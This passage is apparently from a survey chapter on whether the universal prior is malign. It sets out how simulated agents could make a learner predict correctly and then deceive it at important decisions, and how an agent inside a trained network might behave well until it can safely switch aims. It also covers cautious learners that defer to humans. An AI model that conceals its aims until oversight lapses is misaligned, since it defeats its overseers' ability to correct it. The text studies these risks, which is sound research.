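The pointer may be the longest part of the intended hypothesis. The observable universe contains about $4\times10^{80}$ cubic metres and has lasted about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds. Picking out one cubic metre and one second by their coordinates takes about 330 bits, and the program also needs instructions for reading the camera there. Some places have shorter descriptions, but most don't.

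The prior does not give extra weight to data that someone feeds to a learner. As Wyeth explains, the observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the intended hypothesis must use bits to rule these out. Agents who want to influence decisions consider only places where someone is using a universal prior for something important, which may leave a fairly short list. The program that simulates them doesn't have to contain this list or define "important", because the agents work these out for themselves.

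Suppose the list has a billion entries and the agents pick one at random. Specifying their choice then takes 30 bits, while specifying the camera's coordinates takes 330. For the table below, suppose also that the laws and starting conditions are equally simple in both universes, and that one suitable civilisation in a thousand attempts this kind of influence. All the numbers except the 330 are invented.

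| What the program has to specify | Intended source | Simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Starting conditions | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Pointer to the camera | 330 bits | – |
| Readout that the agents control | – | 60 bits |
| Chance that the agents try | – | 10 bits |
| Their choice of our data | – | 30 bits |
| Total | 530 bits | 300 bits |

With these numbers, the agents have odds of $2^{230}$ to 1. The last two rows are included because only some of the programs with agents in them will print our data. They aren't instructions in a program, but they reduce the total weight just as extra length would.

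The comparison can be put more generally. Let $\alpha$ be the total weight of programs whose agents try to influence users of the prior, and $\beta$ the total weight that the intended sources give to data from all important uses of it. Suppose the agents divide their efforts among these uses in the same proportions as the prior does. If the intended source gives our data a weight of $w$, the agents give them $\alpha w/\beta$, so the odds in the agents' favour are

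$$\frac{\alpha w/\beta}{w}=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The weight $w$ cancels, so the complexity of our own camera doesn't matter. This is in effect Christiano's test: if "a readout that agents control" is easier to specify than "an important prediction", the agents outweigh the intended source in every important prediction. In the table, $\alpha$ is $2^{-270}$ and $\beta$ is about $2^{-500}$.

A program without agents could use the same shortcut. It could search all simple universes for important uses of the prior and print the data from one of those uses, with no agents choosing to deviate from it later. Christiano replies that this program would have to describe the prior in the prior's own language, and that even simple interpreters are much longer than the rules of the simplest universes. The program would also have to define what counts as an important decision. But specifying the agents'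 universe also adds length, and nobody has worked out which program is shorter.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, reaches a similar conclusion without counting bits. In the paper's example, humanity must either fight neighbouring aliens or surrender to them, and it asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president would approve of each choice ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulating oracles at such moments takes little compute, so simulated oracles may greatly outnumber real ones. If it thinks most simulators would favour the aliens, it will expect them to show the president approving of surrender and regretting war. Its honest forecast then favours surrender, even if humanity would easily win the war.

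Matolcsi's version of the argument relies on large numbers of simulations. In Solomonoff's prior, one simulation is enough if it has a short description. Running a trillion copies doesn't necessarily help. If it takes 40 more bits to specify which copy to read, each copy's weight is divided by about a trillion, so all the copies together have no more weight than a single simulation that doesn't need those bits.

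### Xu's estimates

Xu tries to estimate some of the lengths, using the Game of Life as an example of a simple universe. Programs for it take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu uses the smallest figure because the agents can concentrate on people whose universal machine favours the agents' universe. A starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square takes 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals might take 2, so the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. For a universe with agents, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

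The other side is the information the learner already has when it makes the forecast, including that someone is using the prior, that they have chosen a particular universal machine, and that the decision is important. Xu estimates this information at a megabyte or more.

Xu makes clear that these figures are guesses. Nobody knows whether any eight-by-eight pattern in the Game of Life would lead to intelligent life. The gap between 1,000 bytes and a million is also less significant than it looks, because the program with agents has to account for the same megabyte of data as the intended source does. Still, the figures make it plausible that specifying the agents' universe would take up a small part of the total program length.

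Xu also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a machine that suits a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand would be important. By ignoring the other universes and decisions, the agents would gain another 30 to 40 bits.

### Does deviating later make the program longer?

A program that copies the true one and departs from it in round $T$ has to describe $T$, so it has less weight than the true program. This penalty may not apply to every adversarial hypothesis.

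Xu replies that the penalty applies to programs with an explicit instruction to switch. A program that simulates agents contains only laws of physics, starting conditions and a readout. The agents decide when to deviate, and the simulation produces that decision without extra code.

A program can predict our world before deceiving us without containing a complete description of our world, so it need not be longer than that description. This is because a short program can generate and run a much longer one. Christiano compares this to simulating the Earth in 1997. Any full simulation of the universe includes the Earth in that year, but the shortest program for the universe may be far shorter than the shortest program for the Earth in 1997 alone.

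Adversarial hypotheses still need some extra bits, because not all agents who reproduce our data will deviate at the decision we care about. If one in 32 does, this adds five bits. Wyeth points out that the learner also gets evidence each time an important moment passes without interference. Such moments have to be easy to describe, so they eventually become rare. The learner should therefore come to believe that nobody will interfere, but Wyeth thinks this could take many years and that the danger is greatest around important moments.

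### Can the agents control the output?

The simplest readouts may be ones that no agent can control. In the Game of Life, a very short program prints the state of one cell at every step, starting at the first. Intelligent life would take an enormous number of steps to appear, and by then the program would have printed a long string that almost certainly didn't match our sensor data.

Xu gives Christiano's reply that the intended source has the same problem. A readout of our universe that starts at the Big Bang doesn't produce a camera's data either, so both hypotheses have to specify a later start. "Start at step $10^{100}$" takes only a few more bits than "start at step 0", and the agents can wait for a step with a short description, whereas nobody chose the camera's start time for that reason. Wyeth still counts the bits needed to specify very late times as an obstacle, since life may have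 to evolve fairly quickly for the argument to work.

A readout might also sample a cell at every step, faster than the agents could work out what to write. They could prepare the whole message first and play it back at full speed. If their physics makes this impossible, they can use the simplest readout they can control.

Another difficulty is that the agents never see the output. They cannot tell from inside a simulated world which events the program prints, or whether a particular state counts as a 0 or a 1. For every program that prints 1 for some event, an equally long program prints 0 for the same event.

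Christiano answers that the agents don't need to know, because they can write the same message in many places and codes. Bayes' rule eliminates the programs that misread the message, since their output doesn't match our data, and the programs that read it correctly keep their weight. The possibility of confusing 0 with 1 adds about one bit to the length of the agents' program, but a program that reads our camera needs that bit too.

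This is a good answer to the claim that agents can't control any output, but it doesn't show that they can control one that takes few bits to specify, which the comparison requires. If the simplest readout they could control took 330 bits instead of 60, the agents' total in the table would be 570 bits, 40 more than the intended source's.

### Would rival agents cancel each other out?

Because civilisations want different things, their attempts to influence a forecast might cancel out. They could foresee this and decide not to try.

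Xu replies that the weights fall exponentially with complexity, so the simplest civilisation may have more influence than all its rivals together. Civilisations also care about different decisions, and perhaps only a few would care about any particular one. Even a hundred equally powerful rivals could avoid a contest if each acted with a probability of 1 per cent. Each would get a hundredth of the gains on average, and would lose less than seven bits by acting so rarely. They might also reach agreements by predicting one another's behaviour, though that is much more speculative.

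Even if the adversarial hypotheses' predictions cancelled out, that wouldn't make the forecast accurate. Suppose these hypotheses have 99.9 per cent of the weight, split evenly between those that predict a 1 and those that predict a 0. The learner will then give each value a probability of about one half, even if the next bit is certain under the intended source.

The objection works better as a point about motives. Agents who expect no net influence have no reason to take part. But if they all stayed out, a single civilisation that joined could gain a great deal. Christiano therefore expects civilisations to keep joining until they hold most of the weight and the remaining gains are small. This assumes taking part requires few resources.

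### Would it cost the agents too much?

To influence us, the agents would have to study many possible universes, find the ones where people rely on universal priors, and predict the data those people have collected. Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalize programs for computing time, but the agents might prefer to use their computers for something they value in their own universe.

Xu replies that the agents need to do most of this only once for many targets. Some universes may also allow far more computation than ours, so their inhabitants could easily simulate us. If only a few civilisations have the resources to do so, leaving out the others puts the adversarial hypotheses at a disadvantage of a few bits.

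Accuracy is a bigger problem, because the agents have to predict our data nearly as well as the intended source does, and a rough simulation of human history may not be good enough. If their predictions lose 0.001 bits more per observation than the intended source's, a lead of 230 bits disappears after 230,000 observations, which is fewer than the number of bits an ordinary video camera records in a second.

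Christiano considers this the hardest part of the argument. He concedes that the universal prior might be harmless once it is conditioned on real data, if exact historical simulations predict much better than approximations and require a great deal of computation. This seems the most serious of the four objections, because each further observation gives the learner another chance to distinguish an imitation that takes little computation from the real source.

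### Where the errors would fall

If the argument is right, realizability still holds, because the intended source is in the class. The bound on total errors also holds, but it is so loose that the agents can do what they want without violating it.

If the intended source is deterministic, the lengths in the table limit the learner's total loss to at most 530 bits. Suppose the agents predict the sensor perfectly for years and then deviate once. The learner gives the true bit a probability of about $2^{-230}$ and loses 230 bits. The agents' program then drops out, and the learner may never make another mistake, so it does extremely well when judged by its total number of errors.

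But a single error can do the damage. In the sealed-room example, the false forecast might be persuasive advice or a computer program that people are told to run. By the time the person comes out and gives a different answer, people have already acted on the forecast.

In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth objected that the agents lose weight whenever they deviate, so enough training should leave them with no influence, although nobody can calculate how much is enough. Christiano replied that the agents can predict correctly throughout training and deviate only on important decisions where people get no feedback, provided they can recognise those decisions. Until then, their record is as good as the intended source's, so it gives the learner no reason to distrust them. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover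 from mistakes.

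## Does the worry about adversarial hypotheses survive its objections?

In Christiano's argument, agents in a simulated universe search for people who rely on a universal prior, then work out what those people will observe. But the agents live inside a program, so they can't compute the prior, which no program can compute. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist asked how such agents could find out what to write.

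### Computable agents and an uncomputable prior

People who really used Solomonoff's prior would live in a universe that no program can fully simulate, so the agents couldn't watch them use it. nostalgebraist concluded that the argument must be about people who use a computable approximation, and saw two problems with that version.

One objection is about self-reference. The agents can influence the approximation only if their own program is among the many it runs. To watch someone use the approximation, they would therefore have to simulate a universe that in turn simulates theirs. The inner copy would run slower than the original, because the agents' computers would also have to simulate everything in between. If it ran a million times slower, agents who had to write a bit in year ten billion of their universe would not learn which bit to write until the copy reached that moment, in year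 ten quadrillion.

The other problem is that people who need answers in a reasonable time will choose an approximation that favours fast programs. The agents' program has to run a whole universe before it prints anything that matters, so the approximation would give it almost no weight. Although the agents can influence the true prior, which they can't analyse, they therefore have hardly any influence on the practical approximations that they can analyse.

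Some commenters replied that the agents may not need to know this much. One compared them to an expert on a panel of ten advising a government. The expert can guess how the officials will decide whom to trust without building a second government. Another imagined people who send a rocket to the centre of their universe to leave a plaque. Anyone who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read the plaque, and the people who left it didn't have to compute anything. The example shows that influence can be easy, but the agents still have to know what to write.

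In 2022, Charlie Steiner suggested a way for the agents to find out. Suppose a universe is computable except for one device that gives forecasts from the true prior. The agents can simulate this universe exactly until someone first consults the device. At that point they know what data the person will enter, so they can copy the data and add the continuation they want. To continue past that point, they can simulate what follows each possible answer, which adds one bit of program length for every bit of the answer. The other computable hypotheses need those extra bits too, because none of them can predict the answers.

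Steiner's method avoids the slowdown because the agents never simulate themselves, but it works only on worlds that contain an uncomputable device. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, our world doesn't contain one. Matolcsi dismisses the computability question, arguing that the simulators could live in universes much like ours and that the forecaster only needs to make reasonable guesses about them. This may be right, but it replaces Christiano's claim about the weights of programs with a claim about what a clever forecaster would come to believe.

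nostalgebraist's rejoinder was that approximation can change the whole picture, even when each error is small. The thin layer of air next to an aeroplane wing takes up almost none of the surrounding space, but a model that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. Here, the people's approximation contains agents who use a coarser approximation, which contains agents who use a coarser one still, and the forecast at the top depends on the whole series. A commenter answered that chess programs face a similar regress, since each player thinks about what the other is thinking, and that they play well even if they treat the deeper moves as random.

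Reflective oracles were designed for this kind of self-reference, and one would let the simulated agents ask about the learner's forecasts directly. The commenters disagreed about whether that would help. If the agents do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts, its only consistent answers are random, and the agents learn nothing. If they do whatever it predicts, many answers are consistent, and the agents can't choose among them. But an oracle that narrows $2^{100}$ possible messages down to two still supplies 99 bits of information. Nobody in the discussion had a mathematical model, so it is hard to say how much the agents could achieve.

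The objection counts against the detailed story in which agents look up the users of a prior and tailor a message to each, but it doesn't show that simulated agents would have no influence.

### Would anyone be worth deceiving?

nostalgebraist also questioned the agents' motives. If every world is computable, the deceivers and their victims are in the same position, since both are reasoners inside programs who are trying to work out which program they are in. Deception takes resources, and it makes forecasts less reliable for everyone in this position. If all of them reason alike, an agent who decides to deceive others is in effect deciding that others will deceive it. They might all refrain, and the prior would then be safe to use.

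One commenter replied that the victims may be more naive, because a designer could build a powerful learner that never considers the possibility of manipulation. Designers who did consider it wouldn't use the prior unfiltered, so there might be few victims either way. The argument for mutual restraint also assumes that one's own choice is evidence about what similar reasoners will do, which decision theorists dispute, and it gives no protection against an agent who reasons differently.

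A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested a related idea. A learner could adopt a policy of never giving in to simulators, and simulators who foresaw this would have no reason to target it. Another commenter pointed out that, from the learner's point of view, adversarial hypotheses are part of what it believes will happen next rather than threats, and it has no other beliefs to use when deciding whether to trust them.

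### Is the universal prior at fault?

Xu attributes the problem largely to the peculiar way Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity. In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argued that many more kinds of learner are at risk, and illustrated this with a story about wizards who summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea. Then it realises that many simple universes probably contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one, and that they would focus on the summoned being because its decisions matter. This hypothesis explains its position so well that it starts to serve the simulators.

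The worry does not depend on Solomonoff's formula. Kosoy thinks the danger requires only that a learner prefer simple explanations, form hypotheses about its own observations, and be intelligent enough to reason about which civilisations might exist. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* calls the study of such civilisations and their aims metacosmology. In principle, people could use it to design an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though Kosoy expects this to be very difficult.

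Kosoy would remove the second ingredient. A hypothesis about a learner's observations needs a bridge rule to specify which events in the world are those observations. In the earlier invented figures, locating the camera took 330 of the intended source's 530 bits, while the agents' program took 300 bits in all. If hypotheses only had to describe the world, the intended source would take 200 bits and the agents would lose their advantage. Kosoy has developed a version of infra-Bayesianism without bridge rules. Some adversarial hypotheses remain in the class, but according to Kosoy they no longer have an astronomical advantage.

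Christiano agreed that this removes one of the agents' advantages but doubted that it solves the problem. He thought a learner would have to choose actions by their consequences and use the prior only to help it do so. Wentworth was more optimistic because Solomonoff's guarantees already fail in worlds that contain the learner, and he expected a good theory of such learners to get rid of the adversarial hypotheses as well. Christiano replied that the problem seemed the same for a learner with a reflective oracle, even though such a learner can belong to its own hypothesis class.

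Matolcsi agrees with Kosoy that the prior isn't essential, but blames the request for a probability. When the oracle in Matolcsi's example advises surrender to the aliens, a farmer whose planet they take over objects that nobody would simulate a farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The farmer and the oracle can both be reasoning well, because their observations are evidence for different things. (The milkmaid in Kosoy's story could make the same objection.)

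They would still agree on what to do if they weighed each possibility by how much depended on it. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for every real one, but the real decision affects a billion times as many resources as a simulated one. The real case then counts for a thousand times as much as all the simulated cases together, even though its probability is about one in a million. The oracle's answer to how likely the president is to approve doesn't include this weighting, and people can't add it afterwards if the answer is a single probability that combines the real and simulated cases.

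Kosoy's and Matolcsi's versions avoid the computability objection because the learner only has to reason about simulators in general terms. But they depend on what an intelligent reasoner would conclude about other civilisations, which nobody can calculate. Christiano's version at least has a definite answer once a universal machine is chosen.

### Steiner's estimate

Steiner expected the prior to be harmless, because there seemed to be too few simple universes to manipulate all the complicated ones. After estimating the program lengths, he concluded with about 85 per cent confidence that the prior is malign, but that this hardly matters.

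Over 80 years, a person takes in about $10^{16}$ bits through the senses. Describing the Earth directly would take far more, perhaps $10^{51}$ bits, so the shortest physical hypothesis simulates the whole universe and then picks out one observer. Steiner guesses that the laws of the universe take a few hundred bits. Picking out the observer could take far more, because quantum events lead to a vast number of slightly different observers.

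The agents' program only has to single out one observer among those who use the prior. Suppose our universe contains $2^{1000}$ observers of the same kind, of whom $2^{10}$ use the prior. The intended source then needs 1,000 bits to specify the observer, while the agents' program needs 10, plus a few hundred to specify their own universe. But if all $2^{1000}$ observers use the prior, the agents' program also needs 1,000 bits to specify the observer, and the bits for their own universe make it the longer of the two.

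Steiner's estimate implies that the prior is least trustworthy where few people use it. Even if many do, the first person to use it for a crucial decision is easy to describe and therefore an easy target. This fits Christiano's emphasis on important decisions, but the result also depends heavily on how common the prior is among observers like us, which nobody knows.

Steiner thinks the result has little practical importance because nobody has a device that computes the prior. Methods people can run ignore universes they can't simulate. A learner could try to reason about the agents instead, but Steiner doubts it could work out what they want without simulating their universe.

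### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument. He assumed that a learner with the universal prior reasons correctly, so if it took the possibility of a simulation seriously, everyone else should too. The agents' influence would then just be a fact about the world that the learner had correctly inferred. In April 2025 he explained why he had partly changed his mind after discussions at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat.

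People know that anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it. The universal prior doesn't reflect this knowledge, which is why the intended source needs so many bits to locate the camera. Wyeth now thinks the learner is mistaken in assigning such a low probability to where its data come from, and that the agents can exploit this mistake.

Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. It would be a remarkable coincidence to find oneself a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in people. Wyeth had expected Ockham's razor to protect a Solomonoff learner from this kind of reasoning. He now believes the learner would give it more weight than we might.

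That makes the argument coherent, but Wyeth still has many doubts about it. The simulating universe would have to meet these demands:

- It must be computationally simple.
- It must produce intelligent life by itself. If the program had to contain a definition of intelligence, it would be shorter to use that definition to find the learner in our universe.
- Life must probably evolve fairly quickly, because very late times can take many bits to specify.
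- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes, which is difficult if none of them can compute the prior.

The worry requires our own universe to be computable, and preferably simple. It also requires the inhabitants of our universe to be able to reason about the simulating universe, presumably only approximately. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't think the agents would start with a large advantage, and he expects them to lose weight over time. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he isn't sure whether the question is purely academic.

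The length of the list is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented figures used earlier, the agents were ahead by 230 bits. If one simple universe in a thousand meets a given demand, that demand reduces their lead by only ten bits, and six such demands reduce it by 60. To erase the lead, the demands would have to be much harder to meet, or one of them would have to exclude every simple universe. The timing of life seems the best candidate for that, because nobody knows how quickly a very simple universe could produce life.

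A comment on the post also suggests a way around some of the demands. The agents might be a later civilisation in our own universe, with access to records of the data people entered into the learner. They could copy that data exactly instead of simulating history, which would solve the accuracy problem that Christiano considers the hardest part of the argument. They would still need a reason to influence forecasts made in their own past.

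In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) mentions malign priors as an example of how a very general learner might generalise from its experience in surprising ways. In the discussion below the essay, he describes how an adversarial hypothesis with too much weight could leave AIXI with a persistently false belief about where its rewards come from. AIXI would still be maximising expected reward, but an observer might think it had acquired the wrong goal. Two months later, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* instead identified the main difficulty as competent learners' ability to interfere with attempts to correct them.

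### Do time limits remove the problem?

A learner that people can run has to limit how long its programs take. Running the observable universe to the present takes about $10^{98}$ steps even at one step per cubic metre per second, which is far too coarse to simulate anything alive. If a learner allows each program $n^2$ steps to produce its $n$th forecast, the limit for the millionth forecast is $10^{12}$. This limit excludes the agents' universe unless it takes vastly fewer steps to run than ours.

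A speed prior, which penalises running time without a fixed limit, offers less certain protection. In the version where doubling the time halves a program's weight, the penalty for $10^{98}$ steps is about 326 bits. But the penalty also applies to the intended source if it simulates our universe. It would cancel a lead of 230 bits only if the agents' program took about $10^{69}$ times as many steps as the intended source. The program might well take that many, since the agents' universe contains much besides their computers, but nobody has estimated the ratio.

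Time limits also exclude the hypothesis we would consider true. In the discussion under Wyeth's 2025 post, one commenter recommended a learner that averages over all programs up to a fixed length and running time. Another objected that this learner could no longer represent our universe, so it would settle on whatever fast program predicted well. That program might itself be a general learner with a better prior and possibly goals of its own.

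The first commenter thought this unlikely, because a general learner running some program $P$ is hardly ever shorter than $P$ alone. The other replied that a general learner can be much shorter than a description of a complex world, because it gets the details from the data. The loss bound doesn't exclude such a program, for the same reason it doesn't exclude simulated agents. The objector offered perhaps \$400 for an explanation of how the error bounds could rule this out.

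Time limits therefore seem to remove the agents in Christiano's argument, which need a universe to evolve in, but not every program that pursues an aim. Kosoy thinks that even speed priors and neural networks are vulnerable to the original threat, because a sufficiently intelligent learner could reason about distant simulators without running them.

### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

One could try to use only hypotheses too small to contain an agent. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the dispute, includes a 2019 post in which Evan Hubinger asks whether minimal circuits are deceptive. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, and its size limits how much it can compute. The minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs it well enough. It would be deceptive if it contained an agent that did the task only to serve some other aim.

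There is a simple argument that the smallest circuit for a task wouldn't be adversarial. The gates that compute when to deviate contribute nothing to the task, so removing them should leave a smaller circuit that does the task equally well. One of nostalgebraist's critics similarly argued that a learner that used its computing power perfectly would have no trouble with agents inside it, since they couldn't predict any better than its other hypotheses.

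However, the agent's aim may be part of how the circuit does the task. If the circuit finds good answers by searching for whatever serves that aim, removing the aim leaves the search without a target. The intended aim would have to replace it, and that might take more gates, just as the intended concept can take more bits than a model of the people who label the examples. Minimal size therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Finding the smallest circuit for a complicated task is also infeasible, and the same critic noted that the learners people build are usually far from efficient.

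Christiano saw this inefficiency as the more basic fault. He argued that a learner that finds and runs a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself is using its resources badly, because it could have applied that intelligence directly. For this reason he agreed that the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. Kosoy objected that a learner can reason about a more intelligent agent without running it, so it need not be wasting resources.

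### Agents inside trained networks

No experiment tests Christiano's claim about the universal prior. Nobody can compute the prior, and a program that simulated a universe until life evolved would take far too long to run. Researchers can look for agents with unintended aims inside trained neural networks, but the results would be evidence about a different claim.

In both the universal prior and a neural network, an agent inside the learner may behave well until it has a reason not to. Steiner points out that the agents arise for different reasons. Agents appear in the universal prior because some short programs run long enough for life to evolve, and they matter because they have enough computing power to simulate other worlds. Training might produce an agent in a neural network because agents are good at solving problems.

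An agent in a network also wouldn't have to search other universes for the learner's data, since the network receives the data as input. Most of Wyeth's demands, including simple physics, the evolution of life and the power to simulate us, wouldn't apply to it. If Christiano's argument fails because those demands are too hard to meet, that is no reason to think trained networks are safe. A proof that the universal prior is malign also wouldn't show that training produces agents with unintended aims.

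The learner's design also matters. A participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's post argued that the original attack works on a learner in which a separate, hand-built component infers which world it is in and the rest of the system accepts the answer. A trained network would probably rely less on such a conclusion, much as people do. Matolcsi also thinks the argument probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, because building a truthful oracle is hard and acting on its forecasts is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

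In the discussion of his 2026 essay, Wyeth considers a closer parallel: a network might pursue reward throughout training and then switch to another aim when, for example, the year changes. He has become less worried about this, because a network that has handled many different tasks and changes of setting must generalise well. If a new date could change its aims, it would probably disrupt its abilities too. This is a reasonable argument against arbitrary switches, but a weaker one against an agent that deliberately behaves well until it can safely stop. Wyeth has also become less worried about that case, though he says he remains confused about it. Michael Cohen, who studies the safety of AIXI-like agents, doesn't consider unintended aims a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

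No theory yet establishes how closely trained systems resemble Solomonoff's learner or AIXI. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth and others announced in July 2026, assumes that agents trained on long tasks become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. Its announcement lists as an open question how limited computation and model size affect the preference for simplicity. One commenter saw little reason to believe that systems trained by current methods would converge to AIXI, because developers use rewards to communicate the behaviour they want, while AIXI treats reward as the goal itself.

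## Can a learner stay cautious when its class contains everything?

A learner does harm when it acts on the forecast of an adversarial hypothesis, or on a model of the labellers instead of the intended concept. In both cases the right hypothesis may still be in the class, making a different prediction. A cautious learner could therefore keep every hypothesis that fits the data, act only when they all agree, and otherwise ask a person.

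*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this plan with a story in which the US army supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, so the network learned to classify by brightness. A learner that kept both "type of tank" and "brightness" as hypotheses would find that they give different answers for an American tank in sunshine, and would ask how to classify it.

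KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows", is a formal version of this plan. Suppose one of the botanist's 1,024 rules labels every mushroom correctly. Whenever the remaining rules disagree about a mushroom, the learner asks for its label, which eliminates at least one rule, so it asks at most 1,023 questions. It never gives a wrong label, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the correct rule is always among them. A majority vote over the same rules would make at most ten mistakes, so in the worst case the learner asks about a hundred questions for each mistake it avoids.

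Taylor and colleagues note that efficient methods exist only for simple classes, and that the useful guarantees need realizability. One framework relaxes this requirement, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

### Some program always disagrees

With a universal prior, the hypotheses that fit the data never all agree on the next label. Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 labelled photographs and is looking at photograph 1,001. For any program that fits the labels so far and predicts "edible", another program is identical except that it outputs "poisonous" for this photograph. Both fit the data and have positive weight, so the learner asks for the label. The answer eliminates one of them, but a similar pair disagrees about photograph 1,002, so the learner never labels anything by itself, however many answers it gets.

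Ignoring hypotheses with very little weight could remove programs that copy another program but add an exception, since each has less weight than the program it copies. It could also remove the true hypothesis, which the learner must keep, because that may have very little weight too.

### How low can the truth's weight fall?

A true hypothesis that involves chance can lose weight through bad luck. To see how much, let $w_t$ be its weight after $t$ observations. Suppose it gives the next observation $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and the learner's weighted average gives it $q(x)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight by $p(x)/q(x)$, so it multiplies the reciprocal $1/w_t$ by $q(x)/p(x)$. Since the observations really do follow $p$, the expected value of the new reciprocal is

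$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\frac{1}{w_t}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w_t}$$

because the probabilities $q(x)$ add up to at most one. On average, then, the reciprocal never rises.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Suppose the price had more than a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching a hundred times its starting value. An investor could buy at the start, sell at that price, and make a profit on average. The chance is therefore at most 1 per cent. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which gives, for any $a$ between 0 and 1,

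$$\text{probability that } w_t \ge a\,w_0 \text{ at every time } t \;\ge\; 1-a$$

If the truth has a complexity of 1,000 bits, it starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$. With $a = 0.01$, the threshold is about $2^{-1007}$. A learner that keeps every hypothesis above this threshold has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever dropping the truth. The weights sum to at most one, so up to $2^{1007}$ hypotheses could be above the threshold at once.

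The inequality cannot be improved much. Bengio and colleagues describe a true hypothesis that gives a particular first observation probability $a$, and a rival that gives it probability 1. The two make identical forecasts afterwards. The observation occurs with probability $a$. If it does, and the true hypothesis started with a small weight, that weight drops to about $a$ times its initial value and stays there. A deterministic true hypothesis never loses weight, because it gives every observation that occurs probability 1.

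### What a safe threshold costs

Suppose the true rule for mushrooms has gained half of the total weight. A program that makes an exception for the millionth photograph might be 80 bits longer, which would give it a weight of $2^{-81}$. This is far above $2^{-1007}$, so the learner asks about that photograph. To stay safe, it would ask a person to label every photograph up to at least number $2^{900}$, because any number up to that size can be described in well under 1,000 bits.

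A threshold of $2^{-60}$ would remove most of these exceptions, but it keeps the true rule with 99 per cent probability only if that rule's complexity is at most 53 bits. Choosing a safe threshold therefore requires an upper bound on the true rule's complexity. The length of any program for the rule is such a bound, but someone who had that program would already have the rule and wouldn't need the learner.

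A person could label a large number of photographs first. If the truth then has a tenth of the weight, a threshold of 0.001 keeps it with 99 per cent probability and excludes any exception that takes more than about ten bits to specify. But nobody can check that the truth has that much weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an extreme case in which many hypotheses match the truth except that one departs from it in the first round, another in the second, and so on. Training eliminates them one at a time, so the truth's weight hardly rises.

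### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the threshold to a learner that imitates a person, the demonstrator. The learner keeps each hypothesis about the demonstrator whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

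Suppose two hypotheses remain about what a forager will do with a mushroom. One gives "pick" a probability of 0.7 and "leave" 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator picks with probability 0.6, leaves with 0.3, and asks with 0.1.

The only substantial assumption is that the demonstrator's behaviour is in the class. If it starts with weight $w$, it stays among the hypotheses the imitator keeps with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. With $q_t$ as the probability of asking in round $t$ and $|A|$ as the number of actions, the paper proves that

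$$\text{expected value of }\sum_t q_t^3 \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking tends to zero. But because $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound on the sum grows at least as the fourth power of $1/w$, while Solomonoff's error bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. With two actions, a demonstrator that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a 1 per cent risk of dropping the truth, the bound is about $10^{1212}$. Even if the truth has a tenth of the prior weight, the bound is about 500 billion.

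The imitator can ask far fewer questions than the bound allows. In the paper's toy example, it replaces a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$, so the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is below one in a hundred million. Each run lasted 32,768 rounds, about 12,300 of which included a request. Across 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, compared with a bound of about $10^{50}$, and no client left. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda reached the bound by a roundabout proof and don't know whether it can be improved. But the example is easy, because the hypotheses have a simple common form and none of them can predict a sudden change in behavior later on.

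As long as the hypotheses the imitator keeps include the truth, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would certainly avoid, because the lowest probability those hypotheses give that action is zero. The guarantee is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely. With two actions, 1,000 rounds and a tenth of the weight on the truth, the bound on an event's probability drops below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability below about $10^{-346{,}000}$.

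### A pessimist with a mentor

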